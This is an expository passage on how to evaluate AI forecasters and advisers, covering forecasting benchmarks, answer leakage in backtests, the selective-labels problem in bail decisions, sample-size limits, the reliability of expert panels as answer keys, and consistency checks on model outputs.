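Judging forecasters by calibration alone can favour the less useful one. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. One of the five front-runners wins, which is 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so the second forecaster is worse calibrated despite knowing much more. The second forecaster does have the better Brier score, where lower is better,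 at about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the first.

Rare events barely affect the average Brier score, though, and this weakness matters in high-stakes decisions. In another of Paleka and colleagues' examples, half the questions are toss-ups and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the toss-ups scores about 0.125. One who is moderately good at the toss-ups but has no insight into the rare events scores about 0.1, and lower is better. A hospital that chose a system by its average score could therefore reject the one that predicts rare deaths.

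### How AI forecasters compare with people

The best-known scores for AI forecasts come from questions about elections, prices, wars and other public events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters were still ahead by 0.017 Brier points. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, by July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

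The superforecasters in that comparison made their forecasts in 2024. The newest systems have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are part of their method. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. But the institute itself concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and it has planned a new round of human forecasts.

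Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, makes a fairer comparison by giving people and AI systems the same new questions. In spring 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answered the same 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It chose the bots for the team by their results on other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not affect the selection.

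For each question, Metaculus takes the probability that each team gave to what happened and computes 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. If the professionals gave the true outcome 50%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it roughly 41%, and a score of −0.26 means they gave it about 49.9%.

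Neither gap in 2026 was statistically significant, but the teams could still have differed in skill, since the 95% confidence interval for spring ran from −4.87 to 2.37. People also took the top four places when Wilson ranked individuals for the summer. In another Metaculus competition, the Cup, an AI beat all the human entrants for the first time in September. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cautions that the entrants were not necessarily the world's best and the cup covers only four months.

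The best AI systems now seem to roughly match skilled people on short-range questions with clear answers. These systems search the news and often combine several models, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that a surgeon consults.

Some of their success may also come from other people's forecasts. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and it shows forecasters the current market price, which is a crowd's forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the published data, found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market and that none clearly beat it. That comparison slightly disadvantages the entries, because it uses a price ten days newer than the one the forecasters saw. But even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying that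 price.

ForecastBench also runs its own basic models with and without the market price. On an index where always forecasting 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored about 71. The superforecasters also saw prices, so they had no disadvantage against the AI systems here. But no market quotes a price on whether a particular patient will survive surgery, and a score achieved with a price is weak evidence of how well a forecaster would do without one.

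### Leaked answers and convenient questions

Waiting for events can take months, so developers often backtest, which means asking a system about past events as if they had not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues show that the choice of questions can easily reveal the answers. For example, someone in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester in 2025 could use that question only because she had died, since a "yes" could not have been confirmed until 2026. A system that knows the tester is working in 2025 can therefore rule out "yes" without knowing anything about her health. At least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and 10% in another, were trivial to answer for this kind of reason.

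Search tools also leak answers. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the engine returned an article about the Electoral College, even though few people connected that date with American elections until January 2021.

A system's training text may also describe the outcome it is asked to forecast, and even a faint memory of that text can inflate its score. Suppose that, without any such memory, the system would give a 20% chance to an event that did happen, for a squared error of 0.64. If a partly remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 60%, the squared error falls to 0.16. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that moving a forecast halfway to the truth in this way removes three quarters of the squared error.

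Testers usually check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Zhang and Stadie tested this check on five leading models, using only questions settled after each model's cutoff, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did better on the older questions, a pattern testers take as a sign of leakage. The models did so legitimately, because they know more about the world close to their cutoff than about the world a year later.

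Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone can't separate this legitimate knowledge from leaked answers, however many questions a tester adds. The tester needs outside information. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a sudden jump in error exactly at a known cutoff points to leakage. Testers can also use a model known to be free of leakage to see how much of the pattern arises without it. Using such methods, Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested in five models that had looked suspicious. Live tournaments avoid the problem, but testers have to wait for the outcomes.

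The choice of questions can distort even a live score. In one set of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues examined, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports a system that matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, but calls the benchmark relatively easy. On a harder set of questions drawn from busy prediction markets, the system did slightly worse than the market consensus.

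Most of these questions are about what will happen, but a surgeon needs to know what would happen under each option. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions ("if X happens, how likely is Y?") about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Even a correct conditional forecast may mislead a decision-maker. If surgeons operate on the sickest patients, those patients may die more often than patients who don't have the operation, and a system could predict those deaths accurately without knowing whether operating helps. The institute is testing causal forecasts in a strategy game that researchers can replay with one change at a time, but hospitals and courts can't replay their cases.

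### The outcomes that nobody sees

A judge deciding on bail wants to know whether a defendant, if released, would miss court or commit another crime. The court can find out only if the judge releases the defendant. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because past decisions select which cases have a known outcome, or "label".

Suppose a judge releases 600 of 1,000 defendants and 90 of them miss their court dates. An algorithm would also release 600, but 200 of those are people the judge jailed, so nobody can count how many of the 200 would have turned up. Assuming that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar records could make the algorithm look better than it is, because the judge may have jailed them for a reason that the records don't contain, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

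Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial way round this in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), using several years of arrests in New York City. Some judges are more lenient than others, and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random, so their caseloads are similar. If a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80, the researchers start with the lenient judge's 90 and have the algorithm pick the ten riskiest, whom it would jail. That leaves 80 released, the same number as under the strict judge. The researchers know whether each of those 80 missed court, because the lenient judge released them all, so they can compare how many in each group did.

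The algorithm did better than the stricter judges in this comparison. In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that it could cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more failures to appear. Those larger figures are less certain because the simulation had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. The comparison between judges can't test decisions to release people whom even the most lenient judges would jail, and it shows only that the algorithm is better at preventing the outcomes the researchers counted. A judge who accepted a higher risk of a missed court date to keep a defendant from losing a job would look mistaken in these data.

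### Randomising the advice

A good algorithm doesn't help defendants if judges ignore it, or follow it in the wrong cases. Researchers can measure the effect of an algorithm's advice by choosing at random which cases the judge receives it in. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyses early data from the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores an arrestee's risk before trial. The judge saw the scores in some cases and decided without them in others.

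Randomisation avoids much of the selective-labels problem. In an invented example, a judge gets advice on a random 1,000 of 2,000 arrests, and releases 700 people in each group without cash bail (money that a defendant must pay to be released). Of those released, 140 get into trouble in the group without advice and 120 in the group with it, so the advice has prevented 20 harmful releases.

The advice has also prevented about 20 unnecessary demands for bail, although nobody can say which ones. Let *N* be the number of people in each group who would have stayed out of trouble if released without bail. Nobody knows *N*, but random assignment makes it about the same in both groups. The judge released 560 of these people without bail in the group without advice and 580 in the group with it, so the unnecessary demands numbered *N* − 560 and *N* − 580. Subtracting the second from the first cancels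 *N* and leaves a difference of about 20.

This method is less precise for an algorithm that decides alone. The algorithm might release people from whom the judge demanded bail in both groups, and we don't know how those people would have behaved without bail. Researchers can then give only a range for the algorithm's error rate, unless they make further assumptions.

In the actual trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) found that the advice did not improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions about cash bail. Imai and Jiang's earlier analysis found evidence, which they call only suggestive, that the scores led to less harsh decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the tool rated as risky. *Man and machine*, which reviews the wider research, concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

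These results are compatible with those of Kleinberg and colleagues, who asked whether a different algorithm could rank defendants better than judges do. The trial measured what happened when a judge received a score and still made the decision. A hospital that buys an AI adviser is in the same position as the court in the trial, so even if the system performs well on its own, the hospital can't infer from this how its surgeons will use the advice.

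### How many cases it takes

Even when every outcome is visible, telling a good system from a better one takes a lot of them. Suppose one system is right 90% of the time and another 95%. The second makes half as many mistakes, which would matter a great deal to patients. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and no more than a 5% chance of announcing one that doesn't exist. By those standards, the number of cases needed for each system is

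*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.05) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 430

Testing both systems on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed, but only if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. A small department may not see 430 comparable emergencies even in several years, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the system.

Rare disasters are even harder to assess from outcomes. If a system fails with probability *r* in each case, the chance that it gets through *n* cases without failing is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *r* gives about 3/*n*, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after *n* cases without a failure. A hundred such cases are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases without a failure, or roughly 4,700 if there is one failure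 among them.

If the physicians in Utah's pilot found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 requests for a group of medicines, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 dangerous ones. This calculation assumes that the physicians would notice every dangerous renewal and that later patients resemble the early ones.

Cases provide less evidence when their outcomes share a cause. Paleka and colleagues describe a system that answers hundreds of questions about American politics before an evenly balanced election. If it assumes that one candidate will win, it has a 50% chance of appearing very accurate on all of them, and anyone who tests many such systems is likely to rank a lucky one first. A medical system may also be right about 500 patients during one flu season because of a single correct assumption about the virus. Those patients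 provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated ones, so a tester who treats them as independent will be far too confident.

### Decisions that outcomes can grade

Outcomes are a good test of decisions that are made often and whose results are recorded soon, whichever option is chosen. Forecasts of hospital readmission fit this description well. A bank that screens card payments learns which approved payments were fraudulent, but may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. It could let a small random sample of suspicious payments through to find out. A court can't ethically release dangerous people to get better data, so it has to rely on cases that happened to go to lenient judges, or on trials of giving judges advice.

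A randomised trial can show how well a treatment policy works for a type of patient, though it may leave out people as old or ill as those the surgeon sees. Decisions such as whether to approve the first drug of its kind, or to go to war, don't belong to a series of similar cases. Historians may learn something from the outcomes, but nobody can use them to calculate a meaningful error rate for an adviser.

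Outcomes also can't show how good or bad a result is, so even a hospital with perfect records could not use them to score an AI system's advice that a small chance of dying during surgery is better than a long decline.

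## Can expert agreement stand in for a right answer?

When outcomes can't show whether advice was good, testers usually rely on a panel of experts or a rubric. Both produce a score that looks like an exam mark, but it measures how well the advice matches people's opinions.

A rubric with true-or-false criteria still depends on opinion, because experts have to choose how much each criterion counts. For *PRBench*, the test of legal and financial advice, Akyürek and colleagues had professionals classify each kind of error before giving it a number. A "detrimental" error loses four to seven points and a "critically detrimental" one loses eight to ten. A rubric might award 10, 7 and 3 points for three good features and deduct 8 for one error. A thorough answer that has all three features but makes the error would score 12, while a cautious answer that avoids the error but lacks the 7-point feature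 would score 13. If the expert had classified the error as merely detrimental and deducted 6, the thorough answer would have won by 14 to 13.

An expert's answer key is of little use if another expert would have written a very different one, so testers measure how much experts agree.

### Measuring agreement

Two surgeons who read the same 100 cases can give the same advice in 80 of them without ever agreeing that a patient needs an operation. This happens if both say "wait" in those 80 cases and exactly one of them says "operate" in each of the other 20. If each surgeon instead recommended surgery about half the time, they would agree on about 50 cases by chance, so agreeing on 80 would be decent evidence that they share a standard.

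Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, is a measure that separates these situations:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the share of cases on which the surgeons differ, which is 20% in both examples. Expected disagreement is how often two answers drawn at random from all 200 would differ. If there are 100 of each answer, that is about 50% of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.50, or 0.60. In the lopsided example, 180 answers are "wait" and 20 are "operate", so two random answers differ only about 18% of the time, and alpha is about −0.11. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the surgeons agree no more than randomly paired answers would.

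Cohen's kappa corrects for chance in a similar way when there are two raters. Akyürek and colleagues found a kappa of 0.589 between experts who graded the same AI answers to 101 *PRBench* tasks. If the answers met half of the criteria, two experts would have given the same verdict on about 79% of the criteria. In a separate check, independent experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid. The experts therefore agreed more on what a good answer should contain than on whether a particular answer contained it.

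The AI judge that Akyürek and colleagues chose had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Whether that makes it as good as an expert depends on how reliably the experts' agreement indicates that they are right.

### A test built from preferences

AI safety researchers rely almost entirely on opinion when they choose projects, because a project may take months and its value may depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could predict which of two project proposals an experienced safety researcher would prefer.

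An AI model wrote 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 (typical of an AI) to 5 (worthy of a full-time researcher) and said how confident they were. Four of them rated the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had rated the same proposals without talking to that researcher. The preferences matched 53% of the time on the first ratings, compared with 50% for random guessing. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% across all the revised ratings. Agreement reached 68% only for revised ratings in which the researcher reported strong confidence. That figure comes from 58 comparisons, so the true rate could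 easily be ten points higher or lower.

Baig and colleagues built the test from pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, including pairs that answered different questions. This gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs. On the 85 pairs that allowed a comparison, other researchers' scores supported the confident researcher's preference 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had rated both proposals, so the comparison combined scores from two people.

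The 19 AI models scored between about 41% and 60%. The best was Fable 5, made by Anthropic, where two of the three authors work. It was the only model to do better than chance, and only narrowly. This is weak evidence of skill, because if 19 people had guessed at random, there would have been about an even chance that at least one scored that high. But luck is a somewhat less likely explanation because Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning, and rose by the same amount when it rated proposals one at a time.

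Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with research. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, one model's stated probabilities changed by 25 percentage points on average. Part of this was randomness, because its answers changed by about 16 points when it was asked again in the same order. The models also favoured proposals that closely answered the research question, although they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved five models' scores by an average of 17 points on pairs that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

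### What the filter removes

The figures of 53%, 68% and 77% come from different sets of comparisons, so the rise doesn't show that the researchers' judgement improved. Their scores allowed thousands of comparisons, but only 92 pairs remained after filtering, and in each of these someone felt sure and saw a large difference. A hospital would get a similar rise if it tested an AI adviser only on patients about whom a surgeon had no doubts.

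Baig and colleagues had a good reason to filter, because a test can't measure anything if its answer key is close to random. In an earlier exercise, they asked researchers to compare AI-written proposals with human-written ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the raters also agreed with one another only about half the time. Raters who choose almost at random will produce a tie however good or bad the proposals are, so the result doesn't show that the AI's proposals were as good as the humans'.

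After filtering, the test depends heavily on a few people and proposals. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and two researchers together supplied 65. Four proposals appear in 40 of the pairs, and agreement falls to about 70% without those pairs. On 16 pairs, most of the other researchers' comparisons favoured the proposal marked as worse in the answer key.

An AI model used recordings of the discussions to sort 129 disagreements between the researchers by their main cause. In 17% of them somebody had misread the proposal, in 6% the text had confused both researchers, and in 9% one of them didn't know about earlier work. Talking can clear up such problems. But 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would work in a new setting, and 21% came from giving different weights to importance, feasibility and novelty. In one discussion, two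 researchers understood each other but still disagreed, because one defended the proposal as a simple first step and the other thought it lacked novelty.

Baig and colleagues filtered out most of the close calls, so their test measures whether a model can tell a clearly better proposal from a clearly worse one. This makes the low scores more striking, since the models struggled with comparisons that at least one expert found easy. Fable 5 scored only 64% even on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the answer key. A future model that scored 77% would still not have shown that it could choose between two promising proposals, as funders often must.

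### The ceiling that noisy experts impose

Even a perfect judge would not score 100% on such a test, because some of the answers in the key are probably wrong. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each expert picks it with probability *p*, and that the experts' errors are independent. Two experts agree if they are both right or both wrong, so

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

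Setting this to 0.77 gives a *p* of about 0.87. A perfect judge always picks the better proposal, so it matches a single expert's answer only when that expert is right, and its expected score is about 87%. A system that scored well above that on a large test would probably have learned to copy the expert's mistakes.

If an expert is right with probability *p*, a judge that is right with probability *q* matches the expert with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). The less experts agree, the closer the scores of good and mediocre judges become.

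| Agreement between two experts | Expected score of a perfect judge | Expected score of a judge who is right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 56% |
| 68% | 80% | 65% |
| 77% | 87% | 68% |

The same formula can correct a measured score. If *p* is 0.87, a system that scores 60% is right about 64% of the time, so errors in the answer key account for little of Fable 5's poor result.

These figures also assume that the experts are equally good. In the safety test, the answer key came from researchers who were strongly confident after a discussion, while the comparison scores came from researchers with any level of confidence. If the comparison group was right 80% of the time, the answer key would have to be right 95% of the time to produce 77% agreement, and a perfect judge could then score 95%.

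The assumption that experts make mistakes independently is more worrying. Experts in a field read the same papers and often have the same teachers, so they may make the same mistakes. Two surgeons who learned from the same misguided professor could agree on every patient and be wrong about many of them. Shared errors raise agreement without raising accuracy, so experts who agree with each other 77% of the time may be right much less than 87% of the time. Where experts have had little chance to learn from results, a high alpha may show only that they learned the same habits. Testers can partly check for this by mixing in old cases whose outcomes they know but the panel doesn't, and counting how often the experts are right.

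The calculation makes sense only if there is a right answer. When two researchers disagree because one cares more about novelty and the other about feasibility, neither has made an error, and *p* doesn't refer to anything. The 77% then measures how similar their tastes are. An AI that matched those tastes could be useful to people who share them, but matching them would not show that it can recognise better research.

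### Agreement on written standards

Experts may agree more if they first settle on what to look for. At the company Forum AI, Goldfarb and colleagues start by interviewing senior experts about specific AI answers, asking for the reasons behind each verdict. They turn the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts then apply the standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settles any disagreements to produce the final "gold" labels. Engineers adjust an AI judge to match these labels as closely as possible, then test it on answers they have set aside.

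The company first applied this method to AI answers about news and politics. For each source an answer cited, experts chose one of six types, such as scholarly or commercial, and noted whether a state controlled the outlet. They also decided whether the whole answer was neutral and, if not, which way it leaned. Goldfarb and colleagues wanted an alpha of at least 0.67 between two experts and an F1 score above 0.70 for the AI judge. False alarms and missed cases both lower the F1 score.

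| What the experts judged | Alpha between two experts | AI judge's F1 against the gold labels |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State control of the source | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Neutrality of the answer | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The two columns are on different scales. F1 doesn't correct for chance agreement, so the 0.97 doesn't show that the AI judge was more reliable than the experts. Each alpha also comes from only two people and is uncertain. For state control, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.52 to 0.83, and the lower end is well below the company's threshold. Goldfarb and colleagues accept that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have produced different labels.

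Written standards can raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easier one. Classifying a source as a newspaper or a think tank takes some knowledge but not much judgement. Readers need to know whether the whole answer rests on good sources, which is harder to judge. The AI judge's rankings of individual sources had a correlation of 0.76 with the experts' rankings, where 1 would mean an identical ranking, but for whole answers the correlation was only 0.37.

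Neutrality takes more judgement to assess, and the standards for it settle some contested points in advance. For example, an answer that argues for one side counts as neutral if the user asked for that, and refusing to argue for that side counts as a failure. An expert who disagrees with this rule can still apply it consistently, so the alpha of 0.72 is mostly evidence that the rules are clear. Goldfarb and colleagues don't claim that their definition of neutrality is the only one or the best one.

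They claim that the AI judge works because it encodes the experts' reasoning. Their evidence is that two AI coding agents did much worse when they devised their own ways of rating sources, with correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 for whole answers. But the agents received only a short description of the task and some unlabelled examples, and they could revise their work only once. They saw neither the standards nor the gold labels, so they had to guess, for instance, that the experts treated commercial pages as bad sources. To find out whether the experts' reasoning matters, the company would also have to test an agent that has the labels but not the standards.

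Goldfarb and colleagues have a commercial reason to find that expert-based grading works. Their company also keeps its test questions private so that AI developers can't train their systems to pass. This is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether they would have given the same labels.

### When economists split

An answer key based on a much larger panel can still be weakest where advice would be most useful. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 language models with panels of prominent academic economists, who have voted on economic propositions since 2011 by choosing one of five answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Gürdal and Torul used 885 propositions and 45,983 individual responses, and treated the most common vote on each proposition as the correct answer.

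The models matched the panel's most common vote on 45% to 65% of the propositions. Individual economists matched it 52.4% of the time, so 13 of the 15 models did better than a typical member of the panel. This doesn't make them better economists, because a model can gain marks by learning the profession's usual view, even on propositions where an economist loses marks for a well-founded minority opinion. Gürdal and Torul warn that matching the most common vote is not the same as being correct.

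Some of the mismatches come from how the models used the scale. The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of their responses, while the models almost never did. If answers one step away from the most common vote also count as matches, the models matched 78% to 97% of the time.

The models' errors were greater on propositions that divided the economists more. The models also did worse on recent propositions, but when Gürdal and Torul controlled for how divided and uncertain the economists were, this trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the models depend on a clear consensus in their training text.

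That may be true, but the answer key also gets worse when experts split. Suppose 40% of a panel of economists agree with a proposition, 35% are uncertain and 25% disagree. The key then counts "agree" as correct, although 60% of the panel chose something else and a few changed votes could alter the answer. A model that answers "uncertain" loses a mark for a view that is nearly as common. Lower scores on such questions could therefore come from weaker judgement, a less meaningful key, or both, and the study can't fully separate them.

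Gürdal and Torul also found that two models gave the same answer 69.4% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for two economists. On the most contested third of the propositions, the figures were 61.0% and 31.2%. Models from different companies agreed almost as often as models from the same company. Most of these models ran without extended reasoning, so newer systems used differently might vary more. Still, agreement among five AI models gives a ministry much less evidence than agreement among five independent economists would.

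### The same expert three weeks later

An expert may not even agree with their own earlier opinion. For *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Chen asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas from 0 to 10 in two rounds, usually about three weeks apart. In each round, the researchers rated six ideas from an AI system and one from a published paper in their own field. They didn't know in advance that the published idea would be the same in both rounds.

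The reliability of the two ratings was 0.586, where 1 would mean that every researcher gave the same score both times. The score a researcher gave would have to change by more than about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the researcher's opinion had changed. But Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

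Despite the paper's title, the evidence for drift in one direction is weak. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The evidence that individual ratings were inconsistent is stronger. This inconsistency still limits any answer key, because an AI can't reliably match an expert who would give a different answer next month.

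Inconsistent ratings can also make an AI system appear to improve. Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the researchers' first ratings and used it to choose the AI-written ideas for the second round. The new selection scored 0.29 points higher than the first. But the unchanged idea's score had risen by more than that, and after they subtracted each researcher's own shift, the new selection scored 0.16 points lower on average.

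Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain was temporary. Their data are also consistent with a real gain of up to 0.45 points, and on average nearly three of the six ideas were the same in both rounds, which left little room for improvement. All the researchers worked at one university, and each had only one repeated idea. The method is still useful, because testers who include some repeated cases can estimate how much of a change in scores comes from the experts.

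### Average, adjudicate or keep

Most answer keys allow only one answer per case, so testers need a way to handle disagreement among experts. They can average the opinions, take a vote, ask someone to decide, or record the disagreement.

Averaging works well when experts' errors are independent. If three such experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). But averaging can't remove an error the experts share, and it may hide a dispute. A proposal that everyone rates 3 has the same average as one that half the panel rates 1 and the other half rates 5. In the safety test, averaging two partners' first ratings produced 57% agreement with the other pair, no better than the 59% for a single confident researcher. Revised ratings from confident researchers reached 68%, perhaps because partners who talk can discover that one of them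 has misread something.

A senior expert who settles disagreements can correct misreadings and apply knowledge that the others lack, but that person's own mistakes and preferences may become the answer key. The final labels don't show whether everybody found a case obvious or the senior expert decided it alone.

Testers can account for disagreement among experts by scoring an AI against the spread of their opinions. Suppose 60% of surgeons would operate on a patient. If testers treat the majority vote as the right answer, a system gets no credit for predicting the split. Testers can instead ask the system what share of surgeons would operate and compute a Brier score for its answer against each surgeon's choice. An answer of 60% then gets the best average score.

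Goldfarb and colleagues admit that their single labels discard ambiguity that may matter, and they plan to mark contested cases to test whether an AI recognises them. Some models may already recognise such cases to a degree. In the economists' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6's reported confidence was clearly lower on propositions that divided the panel, while Grok 4.1's hardly changed.

Measuring the spread of opinion takes a lot of experts. If 60% of all surgeons would operate, about a third of random panels of ten will include either four or fewer who would, or eight or more. Even an exact figure of 60% would not mean that surgery has a 60% chance of being the better choice, because the evidence may be against one side, as in the disagreement among Dutch specialists over shoulder surgery.

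The best way to turn expert opinions into an answer key depends on why the experts disagree, so testers need to collect reasons along with verdicts. If an expert has misread a scan, testers should correct the mistake. If experts apply the same standard unevenly, averaging their verdicts will help. If they expect different results from a treatment, the answer key should record both expectations until there is better evidence. If they disagree about how much risk a longer life is worth, a vote among surgeons can't settle the question for a woman with a blocked bowel, because the answer should depend on her own priorities.

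## What do consistency and stated reasons reveal?

Testers who have no recorded outcomes and no reliable panel of experts can still learn something from the AI system itself. They can ask it related questions and look for answers that can't all be right. They can also check whether the reasons it gives influenced its answer. Testers can use both methods even on questions that nobody knows how to grade.

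### Contradictions

Suppose a system gives an event a 70% chance of happening and, when asked separately, a 45% chance of not happening. The two probabilities add up to more than 100%. Someone who trusts both might pay $0.70 for a bet that returns $1 if the event happens, and $0.45 for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one bet will pay out, so this person spends $1.15, gets back $1 and loses $0.15 whatever happens.

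The contradiction also sets a minimum on the system's error. A 45% chance that the event won't happen implies a 55% chance that it will, so the system has in effect given the same event both 70% and 55%. Whatever the true chance is, at least one of these figures is wrong by 7.5 points or more. The contradiction doesn't limit how large the error could be. If the true chance is 5%, for example, both figures are wrong by at least 50 points.

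A program can sometimes improve contradictory forecasts without knowing what will happen. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) describes one, ArbitrageForecaster, that adjusts another system's forecasts to make them consistent. For example, a system might give a 70% chance that an event will happen and a 45% chance that it won't. If each forecast is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, replacing these with about 63% and 37% improves the total score whether or not the event happens.

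The repaired system may still give inconsistent forecasts. If someone asks it about the opposite event, it compares the forecast for that event with one for the opposite of the opposite, and the underlying model may answer this double negative differently from the original question. The repaired forecasts can also be far from the truth, because the program adds no information about the event.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed such checks for systems that may be better than any human examiner. An examiner may not be able to tell how good a chess position is, but still knows that two equivalent positions must have the same value. The researchers found a chess engine that gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions. Sports records can only improve over time, but GPT-4 forecast records that got worse again. An AI judge granted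 a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to his or her criminal record.

A system that contradicts itself can still be useful, but the contradiction shows that at least one of its answers is wrong, even when nobody can tell which.

The strength of this proof depends on the rule behind the check. Equivalent chess positions must logically have equal values, but the rule that an extra felony can't help a defendant is an opinion, though a very reasonable one. It could fail if, for example, the record of the extra felony also showed that the defendant had attended every hearing while on bail. Checks that come closer to real judgement depend more on people agreeing about which facts should matter.

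### Asking again with small changes

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the simplest check of their consistency is to ask the same question again. If a model recommends surgery in 70% of runs and waiting in 30%, two surgeons who ask about the same patient will get conflicting advice 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). Developers can hide this variation by running the model many times and reporting the majority answer, which makes the advice repeatable but adds no information about the patient.

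Testers need to measure this random variation before they can measure the effect of anything else. For example, if Baig and colleagues had not repeated runs with the research proposals in the same order, they would have blamed the order for changes that were partly random.

Testers can also reword a question without changing its content. A surgeon might write that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die from it, and the AI's advice should be the same. It should also stay the same if the surgeon lists the options of surgery and waiting in a different order, or changes the patient's surname.

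A program that recommends surgery for everybody would pass all of these tests, so testers also have to change facts that *should* matter. If a new scan shows that the bowel has lost its blood supply, a model that had recommended waiting a week should change its advice. Good judgement requires both ignoring irrelevant facts and responding to relevant ones, and lawyers have run an experiment that tests real judges on both.

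### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a slightly modified version of a real appeal from an international tribunal. The lawyers' arguments concerned one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether a precedent (an earlier court decision) supported the lower court's ruling and whether the defendant came across as sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

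The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the ruling against the two defendants differed by 45%. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics. Only about 15 of the 31 judges saw each defendant, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent, and the true effect of sympathy may be much smaller or larger than 45%.

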